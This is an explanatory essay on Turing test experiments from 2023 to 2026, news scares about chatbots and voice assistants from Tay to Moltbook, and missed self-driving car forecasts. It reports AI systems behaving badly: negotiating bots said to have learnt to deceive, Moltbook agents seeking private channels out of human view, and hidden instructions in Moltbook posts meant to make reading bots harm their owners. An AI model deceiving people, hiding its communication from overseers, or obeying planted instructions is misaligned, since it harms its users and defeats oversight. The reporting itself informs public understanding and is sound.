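The 2023 players had volunteered for a game about spotting machines, and about half played more than once. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people for the 2024 experiment through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned participants to roles, gave each a single five-minute game, and registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

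GPT-3.5's result shows how unstable such scores can be. With an earlier form of the same prompt, it had scored 14% over 28 games in 2023. The revised prompt or a newer version of the model probably made the difference. The judges had not simply become more gullible, since ELIZA and the real people scored almost the same in both years.

The title of the 2024 paper is a little too strong. The judges' verdicts on GPT-4 were statistically no different from coin tosses, which met the standard the researchers had registered. But the judges called real people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so as a group they could tell them apart to some extent. At the study's rates of correct identification, 67% for people and 46% for GPT-4, a judge who met each equally often would be right in about 56% of games, which is poor but better than guessing.

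The three-party game removes this difficulty because the judge has to choose between two partners. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used this format, first with 126 undergraduates and then with 158 people from Prolific. Judges typed to both partners on a split screen for five minutes. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when a prompt told it to act as an introverted young person steeped in internet culture. With the same prompt, they chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of games.

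Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA scored 23% and GPT-4o 21%. GPT-4o did much worse than the older GPT-4 had done in 2024, perhaps because GPT-4o had no persona and its judges could compare it directly with a person.

The 73% figure is also strange because a perfect imitation of a person would score 50%. Judges who chose the machine nearly three times out of four must have expected people to type in a way that the machine matched better than the people did. Dolan reports that judges tended to choose a partner who made small typing mistakes, seemed not to know something, or answered directly without sounding formal. A model can do all of these when instructed, while a real participant who spells well may seem less human to the judges.

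Turing expected judges to be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without personas, they were right 64% and 62% of the time, so even the versions that failed the 50% standard met his forecast, roughly a quarter of a century late. If the pass mark were still 30%, these versions would have passed too, although judges usually identified them as machines.

To see whether more time would help judges, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people and gave them fifteen minutes. Judges chose GPT-5, with a persona, as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa again in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time seems to have helped them against ELIZA but not against LLaMa. GPT-5 did less well than GPT-4.5 had, but it is a different model, so the result doesn't show that the extra time caused the drop.

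| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026, five minutes | 2026, fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden partners | One | One | Two | Two |
| Best language model | GPT-4: 49.7% | GPT-4: 54% | GPT-4.5: 73% | GPT-5: 59% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Real people | 66% | 67% | 27% against GPT-4.5 | 41% against GPT-5 |

Each percentage is the share of games in which judges decided that the partner was human. In the last two columns, the figure for real people is 100% minus the language model's figure.

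### A contrary result and a surprise in Finland

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) argued that none of the studies that claimed a pass had followed Turing's instructions faithfully. In their own test, they set no time limit and also ran the game with a man imitating a woman, the comparison Turing asked for. All but one participant identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo.

This is a real objection to saying that "AI" in general has passed, but it conflicts with the later results less than it seems to. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and judges in San Diego also easily identified GPT-4o as a machine when it had no persona. The different models and prompts could explain the different outcomes even if both experiments were sound. Unlimited time may also have helped Temtsin's judges, although the San Diego experiment suggests that a few extra minutes do not help much against a model with a good persona.

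Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to find a place where a model would fail. They expected Finland to be difficult because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language. They registered this prediction before running the experiment with ChatGPT 5.2. Participants could ask what they liked, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

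The prediction failed. After 36 games, 17 judges had identified the machine correctly, 16 had chosen wrongly and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took slang and loose grammar as signs of a person and the model used both. They did better when they asked about personal experience.

The researchers also addressed a common complaint about the San Diego results, that people had written the persona that made the models convincing. In Finland, the model wrote its own role instructions from the description of the game that the human players received. The researchers added only that its answers should be about as long as the other player's. This helped the model somewhat, since the length of an answer can reveal that a machine wrote it.

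However, thirty-six games is a small sample. Segersven and Henttonen score the outcome from −1, when every judge is wrong, to 1, when every judge is right. The average was 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right much more often than wrong. The experiment therefore did not find that Finns can spot the machine, but it was too small to rule it out. The 2024 experiment in San Diego dealt with this problem by including ELIZA. Its judges reliably spotted it, which showed that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a poor imitation.

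Later work mostly points the same way. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, on tasks that included conversation, describing pictures and estimating colours. Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder test, in which a model had to pass as a particular man to his friends and colleagues. Judges chose the real man over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to distinguish that result from chance.

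### How people received the two claims

A weak claim to have passed the Turing test made news around the world in 2014. A stronger result appeared as a draft in the spring of 2025 and as a journal article in May 2026, and people wrote about it both times.

In TechNews' *AI didn't outsmart us, it out-socialized us* (2025), a student wondered whether a bot had just manipulated him emotionally. After the journal published the paper, *Era podrobionych ludzi* ("The era of counterfeit people"), on the Polish site Geekweek, presented the result as the first pass in history. Rao (2026) covered it for The Week in *AI has passed the Turing test*, though under the label "Under the Radar". Bradley (2026) reported the result in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, but thought the test somewhat antiquated and noted that AI had already passed it the year before.

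The claim that the better result got less attention is only an impression until someone measures the coverage, which can't be done from a few articles. It would take a count of news stories from comparable outlets over the same number of weeks, with the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026 counted separately.

The two results differ more clearly in how they were announced. Reading called its result a historic milestone. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* called its own the first empirical evidence of a pass, but it also quoted Bergen, one of the researchers, playing down the test's link with intelligence. He said that seeing machines pass the test "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that increasingly it measures humanlikeness.

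The result also seems to have had little effect on the wider argument about AI. The warnings of late 2026 are mostly about machines that break into computer systems, weaken encryption or escape their developers' control. Few people now cite a chatbot's ability to pass as a person as a reason to expect catastrophe, although Turing's test was for decades the field's most famous milestone.

### Why a pass no longer impresses

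One explanation is the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The standard example is chess, which many people had regarded as a high point of human thought. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, people commonly said that it had only searched through enormous numbers of positions.

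People sometimes change a test of intelligence because they have learned something, though it can look like cheating when a machine is close to passing. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue could only play chess, so he was right to give up the prediction.

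We can separate honest doubt from the AI effect by checking when people first raised an objection, since one raised only after a machine succeeded may be an excuse. The main objections to the Turing test are much older than the first convincing pass. Jones and Bergen recount that critics argued as early as 1964 that the test was too easy, and that John Searle and Ned Block argued in the early 1980s that outward behaviour could never prove intelligence. A person who agreed with them then and is unimpressed now has not changed their standard. The AI effect fits better with people who accepted the test for years and lost interest once a machine passed it, but counting them would require a survey that followed the same people over time.

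Familiarity is a simpler explanation. In 2014 most people had never held a long conversation with a program, so the news that one could pass as a boy was surprising. By 2025 hundreds of millions had used ChatGPT or something like it, and an experiment that confirmed what readers already suspected was less newsworthy. Even in 2023, Jones and Bergen noted widespread speculation that GPT-4 would pass or had in effect already done so.

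The experiments show some evidence of this change. In 2024, judges mistook a third of the real people for machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that people are easy to recognise when programs are poor, but that as people expect more of the programs, they begin to suspect each other of being machines.

People seem to be no longer surprised when a machine fools them, but familiarity has not clearly made them better at spotting one. In 2023, judges who knew more about language models did somewhat better, but in 2024 they did not. In Finland, 83 per cent of the people who registered for the experiment said they used language models.

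The remaining explanation is that people have good reasons to doubt what a pass shows. A judge may fail to spot a machine because its text contains no clues, or because the judge misses them. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. More than 3,800 people read pairs of short written answers about the same story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and were asked which was which. They did better than chance, though less so with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. A simple statistical model, using features such as typing errors and punctuation, told GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers did contain clues, and the judges used only some of them.

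Those were single answers rather than live conversations, but the conversations from San Diego give a similar result. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jones, tested automatic detectors on 557 pairs of these conversations. The human judges had been right in 54.6% of these games, while the best detector, a commercial product called GPTZero, was right in 89.4%. When the machine had a persona, the human judges' accuracy fell to about 40%, but GPTZero's held steady. GPTZero did only a little better than guessing on ELIZA, because ELIZA's text is so unlike a language model's. So the models could pass as human to a person who was reading quickly and relying on typing style, but their conversation still differed from a person's.

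Judges also seldom asked questions that might reveal a lack of intelligence. In the 2024 experiment, 36 per cent made small talk, while only 13 per cent asked about knowledge or reasoning. Those who asked about logic or maths were right 78 per cent of the time, but this doesn't prove that the questions helped, since better judges may ask better questions. By 2026, a wrong answer to a sum could hardly count against a machine's intelligence, because the model might well have been instructed to get it wrong as part of its persona.

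These doubts are sound, but they can't explain why the reaction changed, because they applied more strongly to Goostman and newspapers ran that story anyway. Familiarity is a better explanation. Because of these doubts, we should treat a pass as good evidence that a machine can impersonate a person in a short chat, but as poor evidence of how intelligent it is.

One fear about chatbots requires only that they can pass for human. When Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 contest, announced Goostman's success, he called it a wake-up call about cybercrime, because a computer that people take for someone they trust could deceive them online. In 2026 Bergen raised almost the same fear, warning of bots that persuade people to give away their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. His warning was based on several controlled experiments, whereas Warwick's was based on a program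 that could not compare a shoebox with a mountain. In this case the early alarm was premature because the machine was weak, as the rival argument holds. Dismissing it was fair in 2014 but would be a mistake now.

The experiments support only the part of Bergen's warning about ability. Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that their results probably understate the danger, because their judges knew they might be talking to a machine, while most people online aren't watching for one. But a swindler has to do more than pass as human, since victims of ordinary fraud already believe they are dealing with a person. The machine adds the ability to hold thousands of such conversations at once, and no Turing test measures how much money that would bring in.

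## Voice assistants and chatbots in the news, 2011 to 2022

Between Siri's arrival on the iPhone in 2011 and ChatGPT's in 2022, most people learned what AI could do from news stories rather than research papers, and some of those stories frightened them.

A technical event can become a public scare in five steps. A laboratory publishes or demonstrates a result, and a reporter picks out a striking detail. A later headline drops the context that made the detail unremarkable, other outlets repeat the headline, and a correction arrives after the story has spread. A story about two Facebook chatbots followed all five steps in the summer of 2017.

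### Facebook's negotiating bots

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) studied haggling in *Deal or No Deal*. Two players saw the same few books, hats and balls and typed messages to agree on a split. Each player had a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to ten points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It learned to write fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, having it practise against another program and adjusting it after each conversation according to the points it had won.

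In some runs the researchers adjusted both programs at once and rewarded them only for points, so nothing kept the words tied to their English meanings. If one program happened to repeat a word and the other responded with a better deal, the training made both behaviors more likely. In an interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

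The paper mentions this drift away from human language only briefly, mainly to explain two choices in the method. The researchers stopped adjusting one of the two programs, so a private code could no longer develop between them. They also gave the learning program a round of imitating people after every four rounds of reinforcement. In its announcement on 14 June, Facebook also wrote plainly that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating" and that the researchers had prevented this.

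The first reports were calm. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) appeared the same day and focused on negotiation. Later that month, the World Economic Forum put the striking detail about language in a headline, *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017), but still without alarm.

On 14 July the design site Co.Design printed a sample of the bots' conversation. A bot called Bob typed "I can can I I everything else", and a bot called Alice answered "balls have zero to me to me to me ...". The article explained correctly that the researchers wanted bots that could talk to people. But it also said of the new language, "Then they stopped it", and Slashdot repeated the line in *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*.

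The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation. On 24 and 25 July he and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly criticised each other's views. Snopes thinks it was probably no coincidence that the two stories grew at the same time.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story spread. On 29 July the website Inquisitr combined the bots' conversation with the plot of the *Terminator* films. Tech Times followed on 30 July, an Indian news agency relied on Tech Times, and many Indian outlets relied on the agency. The agency also placed the incident a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, although Facebook had described it more than five weeks before the quarrel. By 1 August, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the Sun in Britain had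 asked "Are machines taking over?" and the Australian channel Seven News had spoken of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

Corrections came quickly. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, and his colleague Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) describes how the BBC sent a reporter to look into the story. The Independent announced in its headline that Facebook's robots had been shut down after talking to each other in their own language, but explained in brackets further down that the researchers had not been afraid. Four years later, Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found the story circulating on social media again, with pictures of sinister robots.

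The claim that Facebook shut the bots down had some basis. Lewis said that the researchers had stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted from English. When BOOM asked the writer of the Co.Design article whether Facebook had briefly shut the bots down to reprogram them, he answered, "I mean, probably?" The newspapers' main error was about the motive, which was what made the story frightening.

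Most headlines also left out a bolder claim in the paper, that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. In the printed example, the bot values only the hats. It first offers the other player the ball in return for everything else, including four books that are worth nothing to it. When the human refuses, it asks for just the hats and gets all ten of its points. The researchers did not program this haggling tactic. But the bot chose its messages by simulating how the conversation might continue and picking the message with the highest expected score. It could do this without knowing what the other player believed, so "deceive" may be too strong a word.

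The bots were not formidable negotiators either. Facebook said its best one matched human performance. It averaged 4.6 points to its human opponents' 4.2, but about 43% of those negotiations ended with no deal, because people often preferred nothing to giving in to a bot that kept rephrasing the same demand. The simple imitator had averaged 4.7 against people, and the training in hard bargaining had lowered the other side's score without raising the bot's own.

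Something similar happened in early 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer) began posting on Moltbook, a social network for bots. Some of them appeared to ask for private channels that humans could not read. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, points out that the cause was probably different. Facebook's bots drifted from English because they were being trained to win points, whereas the models on Moltbook had finished their training and were writing what a bot would plausibly post. Their training text included science fiction and, Batra noted, doubtless also the news coverage of his experiment. A researcher who traced three of the most widely shared screenshots found that two led to people marketing messaging apps for AI and that the third showed a post that did not exist.

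Kahn does not think the underlying worry is foolish. In several experiments, agents that learn by working together have invented codes. If developers rely more on that kind of training, people may find the agents' messages hard to monitor. A similar fear about a different system could be correct, even though the fear of 2017 rested on a misreport.

### Siri, Alexa and the people listening

Other fears of the period were accurate, though about more ordinary harms. Apple released Siri in 2011 and Amazon released Alexa in 2014, and both companies presented them as assistants that people could simply talk to. People mostly used them to set timers, play music and ask about the weather. Users worried about having a microphone in the kitchen, and few feared that such a program would take over.

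A smart speaker must listen constantly for its wake word, such as "Alexa". It does this on the device and sends a recording to the company only after it detects the word. But it sometimes mistakes another sound for the wake word and records people who don't know it is recording.

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to Alexa recordings, transcribe them and correct the software. In July the Guardian reported that contractors who checked Siri's answers regularly heard confidential medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had started by accident. Apple suspended the checks, apologised, and said it would in future use recordings only from people who had agreed.

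Regulators and courts took longer to act. In 2023 the American government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings for too long and of undermining parents' requests to delete them, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. In a settlement made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to end a class action over accidental recordings. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

So people who feared that strangers might hear what they said at home were right. A stronger claim, that companies record everyday conversations to choose which advertisements to show, remains unproven. Some of the people who sued Apple said they had seen advertisements for things they had only talked about. Apple denied using Siri recordings this way, and the case was settled without a court ruling on the question.

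Poor speech recognition made these harms worse, since better software would have switched on by mistake less often and needed fewer people to check its output. The harms therefore do not fit the view that early fears came to little because the machines were weak.

### Tay

Microsoft had good reason to expect its chatbot Tay to be popular, because a similar one it ran in China, XiaoIce, already had some 40 million users. Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you", much as we would expect from the ELIZA effect. Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that XiaoIce's success made the company wonder whether a chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture.

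Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported the promise that Tay would become smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it had posted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended it. Microsoft apologised on 25 March and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a weakness, but took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

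Motherboard called Tay "the racist, Holocaust-denying, Hitler-loving AI of all our nightmares". A writer for the Telegraph called it AI at its very worst and "only the beginning". Tay had no political views, so these phrases are misleading if read to mean that it had become hateful. In some of its worst posts, it was only repeating what a user had told it to say.

A better reason to worry was that hostile strangers got control of what Tay wrote within hours, even though Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and tested it under what the company called a variety of conditions. Its experience with XiaoIce had not prepared the company for this, because a system's good record with one group of users is weak evidence of how it will perform with users who are trying to break it.

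The weakness still exists in a different form. Kahn cites an analysis that found that 2.6% of Moltbook posts contained hidden instructions meant to make any bot that read them harm its owner. Some of these bots could do more damage than Tay, which could only embarrass Microsoft and insult people, because they could operate their owners' computers.

### Duplex and the duty to disclose

At its developers' conference on 8 May 2018, Google played recordings of a program called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings, and the audience cheered. The voice sounded human, and the program did not tell the people who answered that it was a machine.

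Leviathan and Matias (2018) wrote in *Google Duplex* that the system could handle only a few kinds of call, after heavy training on each, and could not hold a general conversation. A restaurant booking is narrow enough for the system because the caller needs to discuss little more than the date, the time and the number of people. Google's engineers added "hmm"s and "uh"s, partly to cover pauses while the computer was working, and found that listeners thought the result sounded more natural. If a call became too complicated, the system passed it to a human operator.

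Those "hmm"s drew much of the criticism. Montgomery's *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* quotes Zeynep Tufekci, a prominent critic of technology companies, who said Google had added them to deceive the person on the other end and called it "horrifying". Google's engineers gave a more innocent reason for the sounds, but her description of the demonstration was otherwise accurate, and no headline had distorted it. Google then promised that Duplex would identify itself, and Silicon UK's *Google's Duplex Now Identifies Itself As A Robot* (2018) reported that it did so in later demonstrations.

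A year later, a restaurant owner who suspected that a caller was a robot could well have been talking to a person. Google confirmed that people in a call centre started about 25% of Duplex calls and had to intervene in another 15%, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). Duplex handled the remaining 60% or so alone, which is consistent with Google's original claim that it completed most of its tasks without help. In the New York Times' own tests, though, people made three of the four successful bookings.

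The state senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's disclosure bill on 5 February 2018, three months before Google played its Duplex recordings, so the bill was not originally a response to them. The law firm Steptoe says that the bill's drafters were thinking partly of bots that interfere in elections. California passed the law in September, four months after Google's demonstration.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) is also much narrower than a general duty to disclose. It covers automated online accounts and forbids using one to mislead people about its artificial identity only if the purpose is to deceive them about a message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. A program that phones a salon to make a genuine haircut appointment would be unlikely to fall under it. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records a later attempt to amend the law,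 but a committee held back the bill in August 2025.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines give voice assistants as an example and interpret narrowly the exception for cases where it is obvious that a person is dealing with a machine. This is close to what Duplex's critics asked for eight years earlier. They were early, but the practice they objected to was already real, and it became a bigger problem as convincing artificial voices became cheap.

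### GPT-2

The warning about GPT-2 was also early, and it came from the model's developer, OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It published only a small version at first, saying that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam on a large scale.

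Headlines soon described the model as too dangerous to release. Some researchers suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity, and others complained that outsiders could not test whether the model was dangerous because they were not allowed to use it. The company released larger versions in stages and the full one in November 2019, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

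GPT-2 was probably not good enough to cause a flood of machine-written propaganda. Its text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and a person who wanted to spread lies could write better ones by hand. Withholding the full model might have prevented misuse before November, which would make this a warning that people heeded. But that doesn't explain why no flood followed in the months after, when anyone with the right equipment could run the model.

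OpenAI's prediction about what the technology would be able to do came true within a few years. By 2024 a successor, GPT-4, could hold a five-minute conversation in which judges called it human about half the time, and machine-written spam and fake reviews had become ordinary nuisances. OpenAI's most serious warning, about the harm from machine-written propaganda, is still unresolved. That harm is harder to judge because propaganda has an effect only if someone reads it and changes their mind.

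### LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that LaMDA, a language model the company had built for conversation, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. He had come to believe this while testing whether the model would produce hateful or discriminatory text. The Washington Post reported his claim in June. Google put him on leave, said its reviewers had found that the evidence was against his claim, and dismissed him in July.

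Lemoine's main evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA wrote that it had feelings and feared being switched off. He and a colleague had compiled it from several conversations. Early in the transcript, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Language models usually go along with the premise of a question like that. When Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 similar questions about being a squirrel, it described life as a squirrel.

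Shane's joke shows that a model's account of its own inner life is almost worthless as evidence when a leading question prompts it. The joke does not prove that LaMDA had no feelings, which would take an argument about how the model worked or what feelings require.

Many commentators brought up ELIZA, with some reason. But unlike the subjects Weizenbaum found hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, Lemoine knew he was talking to a program, and he knew far more than most people about how such programs work. Weizenbaum had hoped such knowledge would protect people when he published ELIZA's rules, but if Lemoine was mistaken, it evidently does not always do so.

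Lemoine was worried for LaMDA and wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. He was not warning that it would hurt anyone, so his claim was not an alarm in the usual sense, though readers who had grown up with films about conscious machines could easily take it for one.

### Voice assistants in 2026

The companies behind the old voice assistants are now rebuilding them on large language models. Amazon introduced a new version of Alexa in 2025, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new Siri. The assistant promised in 2011, one that can handle most requests in ordinary speech, is much closer than it was when people used Siri to set timers.

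To keep that promise, an assistant needs access to its owner's messages, calendar and accounts, and permission to act on them. Batra, the former Facebook researcher who regards the excitement over Moltbook's bots as a repeat of 2017, nonetheless told Kahn that he would not put OpenClaw, the software that runs many of those bots, on any device with personal information, and called it a "security nightmare". He has a commercial interest, since his own company is building an assistant. But the security firm Wiz had found an unprotected Moltbook database that exposed private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the keys that programs use to log in to other services.

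The old fear of eavesdropping also becomes more serious when an assistant can act on what it hears. In 2019 a speaker that started by accident might send a stranger a recording of a private conversation. An assistant with access to its owner's accounts could start by accident, mistake a remark for an instruction, and send an email or buy something before anyone noticed.

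## Self-driving cars: the forecasts and why they came late

Companies building self-driving cars often gave a year for their arrival, unlike most people who predicted where chatbots would lead, so we can check their forecasts more strictly than most claims about AI. Nearly all of their dates passed without the promised car. The cars came later and in fewer places than promised, and by 2026 Americans were taking about half a million paid driverless rides a week.

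Many new cars can steer and brake on a motorway while the driver watches the road. Most of the forecasts were about a car that needs nobody at the wheel, which is much harder to build. On the scale published by the engineering body SAE International, such a car is at level 4 if it can drive itself only in certain places or weather, and at level 5 if it can drive itself anywhere.

### Promises with dates

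| Date | Who | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents rode from April 2017 with a safety driver at the wheel. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020 |
| 2014 | Daimler's chairman | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025 | Daimler announced a "reality check" in November 2019 and missed the date |
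| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His team is committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | In late 2019 Waymo had about 1,500 monthly users in one suburb of Phoenix |
| October 2015 | Toyota | Cars that drive themselves on motorways, from entry to exit, will be on sale around 2020 | Toyota began selling such a system in Japan in April 2021, but the driver had to supervise it |
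| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals will carry ride-hailing passengers by 2021 | Ford never launched it, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing the technology |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, when people still drove nearly all its cars |
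| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip in 2017 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis will be running in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging passengers in San Francisco in 2022, and GM shut the service down in 2024 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | One million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | There were none in 2020. Tesla began a trial in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat |

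Brin's forecast came closest. People in Phoenix could ride in self-driving cars with an engineer at the wheel five months before his deadline. If those rides don't count, his forecast was three years too early. Toyota, which had promised much less than the others, was only about a year late.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has followed these forecasts for years. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, recalls agreeing with the investor Kai-Fu Lee that they would both eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020. He also keeps a slide of twenty industry forecasts that he copied from a web page in March 2017. The deadlines for eighteen of them had passed by January 2026, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts none of those as fulfilled.

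### Why the dates slipped

Computers could handle ordinary driving early on. In July 1995, two Carnegie Mellon University researchers crossed the United States in a minivan. A computer steered for 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brake. A passenger might well have thought the problem of self-driving was nearly solved.

A person at the wheel hides how much work is left. A car that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand miles gives an excellent demonstration, because most passengers never see a mistake and the driver corrects any that happen. Without the driver, the same car is useless as a taxi. Before the company can remove the driver, it has to deal with the remaining mistakes, which come from a very large number of rare situations.

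An invented example shows how this misleads forecasters. Suppose a car can have ten common kinds of problem, each occurring once in 10,000 miles, and ten thousand rare kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The common kinds together cause one problem per 1,000 miles, and so do the rare kinds, so the car has a problem every 500 miles. After 100,000 miles of testing, the engineers will have seen all the common kinds but only about a hundred of the rare ones. If they fix everything they have seen, the car will have a problem about every 1,000 miles.

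After the problems halved so quickly, the next 100,000 miles would reduce them by only about 1%, and halving them again would take nearly 7 million miles. A manager who expected that quick pace to continue might promise a finished car within a couple of years.

Real engineers do better than this, since a fix for one rare situation often helps with similar ones, and they can test the car on others in simulation. They can also limit the conditions the car faces. Waymo's early service in Chandler, Arizona, did not run in the rain, and at first it carried only a few hundred pre-approved riders. Restrictions like these made a driverless service possible years before one could have run everywhere.

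As the fleet grows, its cars encounter rare situations more often. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that rate, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles will come up about once a month in that state alone.

Brooks met one such situation outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on a steep, narrow street, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past the overhanging load. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed away, and had to do this three times before it turned round. He thinks the car had called for human help by then. In his view, any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round at once.

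Repairs don't always hold, either. Waymo began freeway service in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In May 2026 the company withdrew its cars from freeways because several had driven into closed construction zones. In June the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), recorded a recall of 3,871 vehicles over the fault. Holt's *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (2026) reports that freeway rides resumed on 29 July.

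On 5 November three Waymos drove into another construction zone, south of San Francisco. The next day one tried to get past police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides in every market the same day, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo had therefore resumed freeway rides after withdrawing them in May, but by late November they were suspended again and the company had given no date for their return.

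CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other situations the cars have handled badly, including flooded streets, a fireworks display and stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software to deal with the buses, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after the company said the fix was in place. In another case, a Waymo followed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then blocked its view of the officer and the car had a collision.

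### The San Francisco power cut

When the right action is unclear, a Waymo car can request help from remote staff, who look at images from its cameras and answer its query or tell it what to do, but don't steer it. A typical instruction might be to give up on a right turn and go left instead.

On 20 December 2025 the power failed across large parts of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat such a junction as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, but also to ask a person for confirmation in some cases. In a statement that Brooks reprints, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. The waiting cars stood still, blocking the road at busy junctions. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

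A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 40 people are on duty and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 80 a minute. If requests arrive at 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes. The same 40 people would be more than enough on an ordinary day, when cars get stuck at different times for unrelated reasons, but in a power cut the cars all need help at once.

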